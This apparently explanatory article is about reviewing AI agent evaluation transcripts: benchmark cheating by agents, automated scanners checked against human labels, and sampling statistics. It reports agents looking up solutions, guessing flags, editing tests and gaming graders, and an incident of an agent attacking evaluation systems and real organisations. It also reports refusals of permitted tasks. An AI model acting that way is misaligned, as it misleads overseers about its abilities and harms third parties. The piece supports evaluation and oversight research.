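The percentages in the table pool all the models on a benchmark, so they understate the effect on the models that cheated. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had one run per task for each of five models. The five bad passes therefore raised o4-mini's score by 1.0 percentage point, and the two lookups raised o3's by 0.4. CAISI found nothing that would change the other three models' scores. These corrections are small, but one point can change the order of two models on a leaderboard.

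The effect on Cybench is harder to calculate because CAISI made different numbers of attempts with different models. Three illegitimate passes would add 7.5 points to GPT-5's score if it attempted each task once, but less than one point if it attempted each task ten times.

CVE-Bench is the only one of the three where cheating clearly made a difference on average. Its tasks ask the agent to exploit a known software vulnerability, and the grader checks whether the target server reaches a certain state. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. Cheating in 4.8% of all runs can account for a large share of the successes. If agents passed 24% of the time, for example, one pass in five would be illegitimate.

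Failed attempts were much more common. In one Cybench analysis, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Agents also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores the tests before scoring. People did not check the detections of failed attempts as they did those of successful ones, so these counts are rougher.

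CAISI's low rates may not apply to newer models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models once each on 23 Cybench tasks and found signs of cheating in 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1%. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs were passes without signs of cheating. Passes with signs of cheating made up 15.4% of all runs, the measure CAISI used, and that is about 50 times CAISI's figure for the same benchmark.

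Much of that difference comes from the set-up. Kouremetis and colleagues, who work for a security company, gave the agents dedicated web search tools and, in this condition, did not forbid them to look up solutions. They also counted a run as cheating if the agent had searched for a published solution, whether or not the search helped, whereas CAISI counted only runs in which cheating had led to the answer.

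They attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but their own follow-up suggests a smaller effect. When they told the agents not to cheat, clean passes rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with a mild instruction and 34.4% with a severe one. The agents could evidently have solved some of the tasks they cheated on honestly, so the original pass rate was probably too high by about 5 to 7 points. The 26.1% figure underestimates the agents' ability because it counts every run with a sign of cheating as a task the agent could not do.

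### What a better grader would have caught

A pass rate alone could not have revealed any of these faults, but not all of them required people to keep reading transcripts. Once AISI knew about B4's apologies, a phrase search was enough to count them. A harness could record "refused" separately from "failed", and its summary would then be enough for this purpose. The hard part was knowing to make this distinction, which AISI's researchers learned by reading transcripts.

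Better graders would have caught most of the grader gaming. Tests hidden from the agent would expose many repairs that only satisfy the visible tests. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that closing some loopholes in CVE-Bench lowered agents' success rates.

A grader can't do much about a flag copied from a website, because it is identical to one the agent worked out. Preventing copying requires limiting what the agent can reach, so CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and, in its cybersecurity tests, allows only software installation and a list of approved sites. But agents had also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation, so restrictions that are too tight would make scores too low instead of too high.

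The frequency of a fault also affects how to look for it. If 30% of a model's transcripts contain refusals, ten transcripts chosen at random will include at least one about 97% of the time. At CAISI's Cybench rate of 0.3%, even a hundred random transcripts would contain no cheating about 74% of the time. Reading a small sample worked well for AISI, but it would probably have missed the cheating that CAISI found. The two institutes have since contributed to a joint guide to transcript analysis. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces the guide and Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts.

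### Behaviour that nobody looked for

AISI's 2025 study wasn't designed to detect cheating, so it could find little evidence of it. The researchers initially read only failed runs, and their scans checked the agents' messages for a fixed list of statements, leaving out tool calls and reasoning. One check of successful runs ruled out flags guessed on the first attempt, since every transcript had at least two messages from the model. But the study would have missed an agent that found an answer by some other illegitimate route.

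CAISI's "other" category made its search more open, but the reviewers were still looking for cheating and would not have counted a transcript in which the agent refused or gave up. Refusals and cheating can also occur in the same set of results and partly cancel out. If a model refuses 10% of tasks that it could have solved and cheats on another 10% that it could not, its score will still match the share of tasks it can solve. Neither institute's corrections would fix both errors, and correcting only one would make the score less accurate.

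AISI later looked for cheating and described the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in July 2026. An AI monitor searched transcripts from its cybersecurity tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules, and found that all five models had attempted some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, which range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The results show that it was worth checking for cheating, but not that the nine models in the earlier study cheated, because these five were different models.

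These rates count attempts, which did not necessarily affect any score. AISI has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Asking the models would not have been a good substitute for this review, because they did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

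AISI noticed some behaviour without searching transcripts. In one misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, an agent set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine cybersecurity test. Their investigation found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

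## Automated scanners checked against human readers

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured the sensitivity of scanners that look for faults in benchmarks. The best scanner caught 93% of the faults that people confirmed, and the worst caught 17%. Neither CAISI nor AISI measured the sensitivity of the AI models that searched their transcripts.

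### Four faults and a four-point scale

Mohl and colleagues started from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which contains 30 conditions that the tasks and grading of a sound agent benchmark should meet. They ruled out eight because transcripts are the wrong place to look. Anyone can check in the documentation, for example, whether a benchmark specifies the versions of its tools. From the eleven most suitable conditions they developed scanners for four kinds of fault:

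- **Access to the answer:** the agent can find the solution, or information that gives it away, without doing the task.
- **Tool failure:** a tool or service that the task requires does not work.
- **Guessable answer:** there are so few plausible answers that guessing pays.
- **Ambiguous answer format:** the instructions leave open what form the answer should take, so a correct answer may fail.

Each fault had its own rubric, with scores from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant no evidence of the fault, 1 meant ambiguous evidence, 2 meant a clear fault that did not decide the result, and 3 meant a clear fault that did. For example, a transcript scored 2 for access to the answer if the agent found a solution online but still failed the task, and 3 if the solution let it pass. Mohl and colleagues counted scores of 2 and 3 as faults in most of their statistics.

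Five human graders first produced 770 labels on a development set, without access to the scanners. The team used these labels to revise the scanners' prompts. Real faults were rare, so the team also planted some. In one variant, it gave agents the reference solution, told them not to reveal it and hid this instruction from the scanner. Many agents did the work honestly anyway, and some of them failed. The transcripts rarely showed clearly that the solution had been available. A benchmark can therefore have a serious leak that neither human nor AI readers could find in transcripts like these.

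The team then froze the prompts and ran the scanners on a held-out test set. It contained new tasks from CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and three benchmarks not used in development: τ²-bench, CVE-Bench and KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. The graders checked a mixture of flagged and unflagged transcripts, 742 labels in all, and the team weighted the results to represent the whole test set.

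### What the scanners caught

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as scanners with identical prompts. Each cell below lists sensitivity, then precision.

| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% / 39% | 42% / 62% | 75% / 37% |
| Tool failure | 74% / 16% | 17% / 12% | 78% / 15% |
| Guessable answer | 93% / 62% | 44% / 69% | 93% / 58% |
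| Ambiguous answer format | 25% / 37% | 45% / 31% | 61% / 30% |

These percentages are rough because Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed cases of each fault but got between 10 and 62. With ten confirmed tool failures, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 42% to 100%. Still, the gap between the two models on guessable answers is too large to be sampling error. Someone who had validated the GPT-5.4 scanner and then switched to Sonnet to save money would have missed more than half of those cases.

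Researchers often report a single agreement score instead of sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues calculated both, using quadratic-weighted kappa as the agreement score. This score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on guessable answers (0.75) and ambiguous formats (0.74), but its sensitivity was 93% for the first and 25% for the second. An agreement score is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a scanner's finding of no problem.

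The 25% figure also shows why people have to read transcripts that the scanner did not flag. GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 ambiguous formats (70%) in the transcripts that people checked. But the six it missed came from the much larger set of unflagged transcripts, so each represented many transcripts that nobody had read.

Using two scanners has limited benefit. Flagging a transcript when either scanner flags it raises sensitivity, but for tool failures about six in seven of the resulting flags are wrong. The scanners can also agree and both miss a case. On the development set, they reached the same verdict about access to the answer in 266 transcripts, but both missed 12 of the 24 cases that people had found in those transcripts.

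The test is flawed because the people grading the test set could see what the scanner had concluded. A grader may adopt the scanner's score after reading a persuasive explanation, or search less hard after reading that there is no evidence. A scanner usually does worse on new material than on the transcripts used to tune it, but here the agreement score was higher on the test set for seven of the eight combinations of fault and model. For GPT-5.4 on ambiguous formats, it rose from 0.19 to 0.74. The two sets contained different benchmarks, which may explain part of the increase.

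Mohl and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do, because they made little effort to optimise the scanners. That is fair as a claim about better scanners, but the graders had seen the scanners' output, which probably made these particular scanners look better than they were. Seeing the output did help graders confirm some faults they would have struggled to find alone. A team could get independent labels and still catch such faults by having people label the transcripts first, then read the scanner's explanation wherever their labels differ from the scanner's.

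### Faults and false alarms in particular benchmarks

Mohl and colleagues report issues in five widely used benchmarks. The evidence is strongest for CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three scripts from a research project and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. Instead, it read the labels in the plotting script and never ran any of the scripts. Other tasks rejected "light blue" because the answer key had "blue". Agents also guessed that a p-value was "<0.05", which is common in published papers.

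On SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the project's actual fix in the git history and copied it, including the comments. Some bug reports used as instructions already contained the whole solution. Elsewhere, hidden tests expected directory names that the task never mentioned.

The other three findings are weaker. On CVE-Bench, an agent seemed to remember a program's secret key from its training. Both scanners and the human grader gave this a 1, because it was unclear whether this was a leak or a fair use of public knowledge. The graders also rated KernelBench's conflicting format instructions as only a potential fault. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was part of the development set. Its problem was a single task with a one-digit answer, and the agent that tried a fixed digit failed.

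The scanners' agreement with human graders varied widely between benchmarks, although the graders checked too few transcripts on each for reliable percentages. The false alarms are more informative, because many occurred when the scanners lacked context about the benchmark's purpose. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages so that the agent has to install them, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a tool failure. On CVE-Bench, looking for off-limits information is part of the task, and the scanners flagged almost every transcript for access to the answer.

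Scanners seem to benefit from having the full record. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, another automated auditor. When its developers gave it complete transcripts from one scientific benchmark, the share of known faults a model found rose from 83.3% to 91.7%. On a second benchmark, only summaries of the transcripts were available, and adding them had inconsistent effects. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

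### Building a scanner in seven steps

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is the joint guide that AISI and CAISI contributed to. Two of its AISI authors, Magda Dubois and Harry Coppock, also worked on the Mohl study, so the two works are not independent. The guide's running example is a scanner for refusals in the Cybench hacking tasks.

| Step | In the refusal example | Must a person read raw transcripts? |
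|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether the Cybench results are valid | No |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Remove empty and incomplete runs, and check that every model has the same number | No |
| 3. Explore the logs | Find out why scores are unexpectedly low | Yes |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals caused the failures | Only to settle doubts |
| 5. Develop the scanner | Define four categories and try them on a few transcripts | Yes, to find the scanner's mistakes |
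| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with human ones | Yes |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model, or rerun the affected tasks | Yes, before publishing surprising results |

Dubois and colleagues admit that the third step is tempting to rush or skip. They suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths, including both passes and failures. Some results deserve special attention, such as a success in suspiciously few steps or a model solving hard tasks but failing easy ones. Reading the beginning and end of a transcript is often enough, although some should be read in full.

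A scanner can't do this step, because someone has to know what it should look for. In the example, the researchers read low-scoring runs and found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases, but when they read further they found clear refusals that contained none of these words. Without that reading, they would have had no reason to suspect that their count was too low.

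They replaced the word search with an AI scanner that sorted each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In a partial refusal, the agent objects but still makes real progress. The scanner had to read the whole transcript, because stopping at the first refusal would have misclassified agents that later complied. The researchers tested it on 10 transcripts and then 20, and found that it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. They fixed this by marking more clearly where the transcript ended and the instructions began.

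To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 runs by hand. The guide reports an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 0.998 out of a possible 1 for telling refusals from everything else. In the Mohl study, the individual scanners scored between 0.14 and 0.74. Refusals are much easier to recognise, since the evidence is usually in the agent's own words, whereas a tool failure counts as a fault only if the benchmark's designers did not intend it.

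The near-perfect score has some weaknesses. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner model under test but then attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4. The labels came from one researcher on the team that built the scanner. The validation also exposed a gap in the rubric, which didn't cover agents that abandoned the task and claimed it was unsolvable. The researchers added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner against the same labels. Because the labeled set had helped change the rubric, it was no longer an independent test, so the revised scanner still needs to be checked against new transcripts that a person has read.

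The revision is also questionable, because it makes an agent that correctly reports a missing file look like one that refused. Finding out how often this happens requires reading the runs in the new category.

### Following a label back to its passage

People can check a scanner's label much more quickly when the tool shows where it came from. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with the company Meridian Labs, automatically prompts an AI scanner for an explanation that cites numbered messages. A typical result might be "partial refusal", with a note that the agent refused in message 3 and continued in message 7. For a simple text search, such as one for missing-command errors, Scout can list each message containing the error. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists other ready-made scanners, including one for signs that a model knows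 it is being tested.

The research group Transluce developed Docent, the search tool from the airline study, and reported that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, had shown agents a file path containing the word "benchmark". The judges in the airline study cited evidence because their rubric required it. An evaluator who asks only for a yes or no loses much of the benefit of that evidence.

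The guide recommends requiring citations because scanners sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. But a scanner can cite the right message and still misinterpret it. In one τ²-bench conversation, a customer service agent told a customer which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 cited the correct message but treated the order number as a leaked answer and gave the transcript a 3, while the human grader gave it a 0. With the citation, a person can reject a mistake like this in seconds.

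Citations are far less useful for finding missed cases. A label of "no refusal" has no particular passage to cite, so a reader has to check it by reading the transcript, or at least a good part of it.

### Human readers make mistakes too

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Mohl and colleagues warn that it may be wrong, because long transcripts full of code are hard to read and their graders often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a fault. They settled ambiguous cases by discussion but do not report how often the graders disagreed beforehand. Some of the scanners' apparent false alarms may therefore be real faults that people missed.

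In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe tests of two agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Human annotators and two AI judges decided whether each run was safe. The organisers kept the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human label on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

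The judges were usually more lenient than the human readers. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as benign. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. One judge labelled a run an outright refusal but wrote in its explanation that the agent had started the task, so a reader could spot the contradiction from the explanation.

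These mistakes are large enough to change the result. The stronger agent behaved safely in roughly 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language. A judge that disagreed with people on a quarter of the tasks, and was always more lenient, would raise the reported safety rate by 25 percentage points.

Seah and colleagues found that human annotators sometimes judged the same run differently, and that some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. The disagreement rates exclude cases marked this way. Annotators also differed over what counted as safe behaviour, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More careful reading won't settle that kind of question, so evaluators have to agree on a rule before labelling starts.

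It matters whether disagreement is random or goes consistently in one direction. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when comparing average scores over many transcripts, but a consistent bias remains however many transcripts the grader processes. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a statistical framework for telling the two apart. In its simplest version, each answer has an underlying score

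φ = β₀ + β₁ × *grader*

where *grader* is +1 for the AI and −1 for the person. Cut-off points then convert φ into a mark from 1 to 10. The gap between the AI and the person is 2β₁. If that gap is −1, for example, and the person gives half of the answers more than 5 marks, the AI gives more than 5 to only about 27% of them.

A fuller version adds a term for the model that wrote the answer and another for the combination of grader and model. An AI grader that is equally strict with every model gives marks that are too low but usually leaves the ranking intact. One that is more lenient with its own model family can change the ranking, which the combined term is meant to detect. Other terms can show whether a grader gives long answers higher marks or disagrees with people about particular questions. The examples all use simulated data, so they show how to measure these biases but not how large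 they are in practice. The framework also can't determine whether the person or the AI is right.

The scanners in the Mohl study may differ by more than random variation. When the team repeatedly ran the GPT-5.4 scanner that checks for access to the answer, the runs agreed with each other at 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with people, at 0.42 to 0.50. Running one scanner repeatedly would therefore not remove most of the disagreement.

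### When a scanner can replace a reader

A validated scanner can reasonably replace further reading when the behaviour is plain from the transcript, the evaluator wants to know how common it is, and people have labelled similar transcripts without seeing the scanner's answers. The labelled set must include enough true cases, and enough transcripts the scanner didn't flag, to estimate the share of true cases it flags. Counting refusals across thousands of runs is a good use for such a scanner. Even an imperfect scanner can give a usable rate if the evaluator corrects for its known errors.

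By contrast, most of the flags from the scanner for tool failures are wrong, so they are useful as a list of runs for people to read but not as findings. A lack of flags doesn't show that a benchmark has no broken tools either, since even the two models together missed about a fifth of the confirmed cases. When one missed case would make a claim false, such as the claim that an agent never deletes a database, a scanner can narrow down what people read, but it can't establish that the remaining runs are clean.

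Validation also holds only for the conditions tested. The development set for the Mohl scanners contained no conversations with a customer, and those in τ²-bench confused GPT-5.4 but not Sonnet, which had the same prompt. The guide therefore advises evaluators to revalidate the whole set-up whenever they change the scanner model.

Changing the model under test can matter just as much. Different generations of models refuse in different words, and agents that openly try to get around a task are easier to flag than agents that take a shortcut without comment. Language also matters. In the joint exercise, people and AI judges disagreed most for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator who moves a scanner to a new benchmark, model or language should have people label a fresh sample from the new setting before relying on the old sensitivity figure.

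## A worked example: reviewing 10,000 transcripts

Even with a scanner of known accuracy, an evaluator has to decide which transcripts people should read. In this invented example, a team has 10,000 transcripts from a test of one agent. In 50 of them (0.5%), the agent does something serious, such as deleting customer records without permission. The team doesn't know this number and has time to read 300 transcripts. For now, we assume that each transcript is short enough to read in full and that readers always recognise the behaviour.

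### Reading at random

The simplest plan is to draw the 300 at random, so that every transcript has the same 3% chance of selection. Each of the 50 cases then has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that they all stay out is about

0.97^50 ≈ 22%

So the team has about a 78% chance of meeting at least one case. On average it will meet 1.5.

If it finds none, it can still put a limit on how common the behaviour is. When the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random transcripts are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

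(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, 300 clean transcripts give a 95% upper bound of 1%, or 100 of the 10,000, which is twice the real number. The team would need 3,000 clean transcripts to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

If readers catch only a share *s* of the cases they see, the bound rises to 3 / (*n* × *s*). The sample sizes that Mohl and colleagues calculated for their scanner study fit this formula. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, they needed about 75 transcripts judged clean by human readers with an assumed sensitivity of 80%, or about 120 judged clean by a scanner with 50%. In the invented example, readers with 80% sensitivity would have a 70% chance of finding a case instead of 78%, and a clean result would give a bound of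 1.25%.

Even 80% may be too high. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people miss more positives when positives are rare. The experiment used a medical labelling platform where 20% of the items were positive, 40 times the rate in this example. One of the paper's remedies is to adjust how often positives appear among the items on which labellers get feedback. An evaluation team could similarly mix known cases into the transcripts, which would also show how many of those cases its readers catch.

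### Reading what the scanner flags

Now suppose that the team has a scanner with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, and runs it on everything.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent transcripts | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 239 flagged transcripts are true cases, a precision of about 17%. Still, a flagged transcript is 33 times as likely to be a case as one drawn at random from the whole set. By reading all 239, the team finds 40 cases instead of the one or two it would expect in 239 random transcripts.

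The team then has 61 readings left for the 9,761 transcripts that the scanner didn't flag. Since only ten of those are cases, all 61 will be clean about 94% of the time. In that case, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 4.8% (the rule of three is slightly off for small samples and gives 4.9%), so up to 470 unflagged transcripts could be missed cases. If the scanner's 80% sensitivity applies to these transcripts, it should have missed only about ten, but 61 readings are far too few to check this.

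The team has to divide its 300 readings between flagged transcripts, which it reads to find examples, and unflagged ones, which it reads to put an upper bound on how much the scanner could have missed. The split depends on which of these the team needs more.

| Flags read | True cases found among them, on average | Unflagged transcripts read | Missed cases still possible if those are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
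| 239 | 40 | 61 | 470 |
| 100 | 17 | 200 | 145 |
| 30 | 5 | 270 | 110 |

If the team only wants to know whether the agent ever deletes records, reading 30 flagged transcripts is enough, since they will include at least one true case more than 99% of the time. To study the circumstances in which this happens, the team should read all the flagged transcripts. A claim that the behaviour is rare depends mostly on the unflagged transcripts.

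In large lawsuits, lawyers use software to pick out relevant documents, a process called technology-assisted review (TAR). They can check the unflagged documents with an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the documents they don't plan to review or hand over. *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes this test. The test has become popular partly because estimating sensitivity from a random sample of all the documents takes so much reading when relevant ones are rare.

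But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make the software look more sensitive than it is. This could happen in the invented case if the team correctly estimated that the scanner missed ten cases but counted all 239 flags as true. It would then put the scanner's sensitivity at 239/249, or 96%, instead of 80%. So people need to read some of the flagged transcripts too.

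### Correcting the scanner's count

The evaluator often wants to know how common a behaviour is. The scanner flagged 2.39% of the transcripts, almost five times the true rate. Two standard methods use human labels to correct a count like this.

The first is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the flagged share into true cases and false alarms. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and θ the true rate, the flagged share is

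*p* = *s* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.005

The formula recovers the true rate of 0.5% only because the example uses the exact error rates. With a false-positive rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, the same 239 flags would imply a true rate of 1.1%. With 2.4%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct an AI's judgements about whether review comments are similar, sets negative estimates to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would be about 0.7%.

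To estimate the corrected rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, the team would need to measure the false-positive rate on about 20,000 innocent transcripts, twice as many as it has. Edwards and colleagues' example has the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women in a survey, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the formula lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the study that measured the test's false-positive rate included only 32 women without HIV.

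If a scanner flags nothing, the formula may not help. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. A check that never flags anything gives the same count whether defects are rare or common, so no formula can turn that count into a defect rate.

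The second method is *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random sample of the same transcripts, and the evaluator calculates

estimated rate = scanner's rate on all transcripts + average of (human label − scanner label) on the sample

where each label is 1 for a case and 0 otherwise. Suppose the scanner flagged 7 of the 300 transcripts in the sample, and the readers confirm one of those flags and find no other cases. The human label is lower than the scanner's in six transcripts and equal in the rest, so the average difference is −6/300, or −2.0%. The estimate is 2.39% − 2.0% = 0.39%. If the readers had also found one case that the scanner missed, the estimate would be 0.72%.

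*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that Rogan-Gladen still works when the share of true cases differs between the labelled set and the transcripts under review, as long as the scanner's error rates are the same in both. The team could therefore use error rates from an earlier validation. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require error rates to carry over from another set, but its labelled sample has to be representative of the transcripts under review. A sample enriched with true cases would bias the estimate unless the team reweighted the sample.

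Neither correction helps this team much. The table gives the 95% margin of error around the 0.5% rate for different uses of the same 300 readings. The margins are rough because the estimates depend on a few cases and a true rate can't be negative.

| Use of the 300 readings | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with the readings used to measure the scanner's errors | ±2.1 |
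| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 |
| Random sample, ignoring the scanner | ±0.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.7 |
| 100 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts, reweighted | ±0.5 |

The two simple corrections do worse than ignoring the scanner because they add noise from its many false alarms. PPI++, a refinement whose formula appears in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), multiplies the scanner's contribution by a weight chosen to reduce this noise. Here the best weight is about 0.17, so the scanner hardly affects the result.

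Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that correction is worthwhile when the squared correlation between human and AI labels is at least about 0.4, and that the AI is too poor to use when it is below 0.2. For this scanner the figure is 0.13, even though its sensitivity is 80%. If the behaviour were more common, such as refusals in 30% of transcripts, and a scanner caught 95% of cases with the same 2% false-positive rate, the squared correlation would be 0.87, and prediction-powered inference would cut the margin from about 5 points to 2.

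Lee and colleagues similarly find that, for a fixed number of human labels, Rogan-Gladen is most likely to beat human labels alone when the true rate is near 50% and the AI is accurate. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

For a rare behaviour, the scanner is more useful for choosing what to read. The team can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the transcripts into groups, or strata, drawing at random within each and weighting the results by group size. If it reads 100 of the 239 flagged transcripts and 200 of the unflagged ones, each flagged transcript it reads represents 2.4 transcripts and each unflagged one represents 49. Seventeen confirmed flags would stand for about 41 cases. Finding one case that the scanner missed among the 200 unflagged transcripts would raise the estimate to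 about 90, so one difficult judgement could double the reported rate.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to check AI judges against a person, with ten audits per judge. It cautions that a sample this small can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but can't tightly limit the estimate of its errors. Even in a simple random sample, ten agreements out of ten would be compatible with an error rate of 26%.

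Correction matters most when an evaluator compares two agents. Suppose a second agent also misbehaves in 50 of 10,000 transcripts, but its writing style raises the scanner's false-positive rate from 2% to 3%. The scanner then flags about 339 of its transcripts instead of 239. This difference would be highly significant in a standard test on the raw flags, although the agents misbehave equally often. Arawjo warns researchers never to run such tests on raw AI labels, even after the AI's labels have closely matched people's.

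### When one transcript takes 50 hours

So far the transcripts have been short enough for the team to read in full. A transcript of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 300 of them would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person, so the team has to read passages instead.

Suppose each run splits into 500 passages of about 1,500 words, and each passage takes six minutes to read. In an hour, a reader can cover ten passages, or 2% of the run. If a behaviour appears in a tenth of the passages, ten random ones will include it about 65% of the time. If the agent deletes the records in a single passage, the reader has a 2% chance of seeing it. Reading ten passages from each of 300 runs would take 300 hours. Even if none of them showed a deletion, the formula for imperfect readers would give an upper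 bound of 3 / (300 × 0.02), so up to 50% of runs could still contain one.

Reading random passages is therefore a poor way to find brief events. Searching for the event works better, for instance by listing every command that deletes something and reading around each result. Dubois and colleagues suggest that reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. They also recommend sampling runs that hit errors or came close to a length limit. Some random reading is still necessary to catch what the search misses.

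Passages from the same run are also not independent, because they share a task, a set of instructions and often a plan. An agent that decides early on to invent its results may go on doing so for hours. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of passages from each run and *r* is the correlation between passages in the same run. If a reviewer reads 30 passages from each of ten runs and the correlation is 0.3, the 300 passages provide as much information as about 31 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they provide only as much as ten, and finding no instances of the behaviour gives an upper bound of 26% on its rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent passages. To estimate how common a lasting behaviour is, reading a few passages from each of many runs is usually better than reading many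 passages from a few runs.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* deals with a similar problem. Its 65,704 pairs of review comments came from only 82 papers, so to calculate the margin of error, the researchers repeatedly drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and kept all the pairs from each. An evaluator can resample whole runs in the same way.

Some behaviour can't be seen in any single passage. Zhang and colleagues describe a coffee order in which a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether confirming is safe depends on items the customer added earlier, so a reader who sees only the confirmation would find nothing wrong. In a long agent run, a rule and the action that breaks it could be hundreds of pages apart.

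AI readers can notice such defects. In 220 of the coffee conversations, the AI judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the confirmation step. Its rubric had no category for them, so it scored nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the check that could have failed the conversation didn't use those scores. In this case, better categories and a check that used the scores would probably have helped more than a better reader.

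Human readers can follow one thread through a run instead of sampling passages. For the deletion example, they might read the instructions, every command that touched the customer records and the agent's final report. This lets them trace the thread from start to finish while reading a small fraction of the run. The method works only if the team already knows which thread to follow, so the team also needs to read a few runs in full.

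### Choosing the sample before reading

Some transcripts deserve more attention than others. Suppose that in 500 of the 10,000 runs the agent could reach a live payment system. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of these, and if all 15 were clean, up to about 90 of the 500 could still contain the behaviour. If the team instead reads 150 from this group and 150 from the rest, and all are clean, only about ten of the 500 could still contain it. However, the possible number in the other 9,500 rises from about 100 to 190. This seems worthwhile if a mistake with real money is much worse than one in a sandbox. Dubois and colleagues similarly advise oversampling rare but critical categories, such as conversations about mental health crises.

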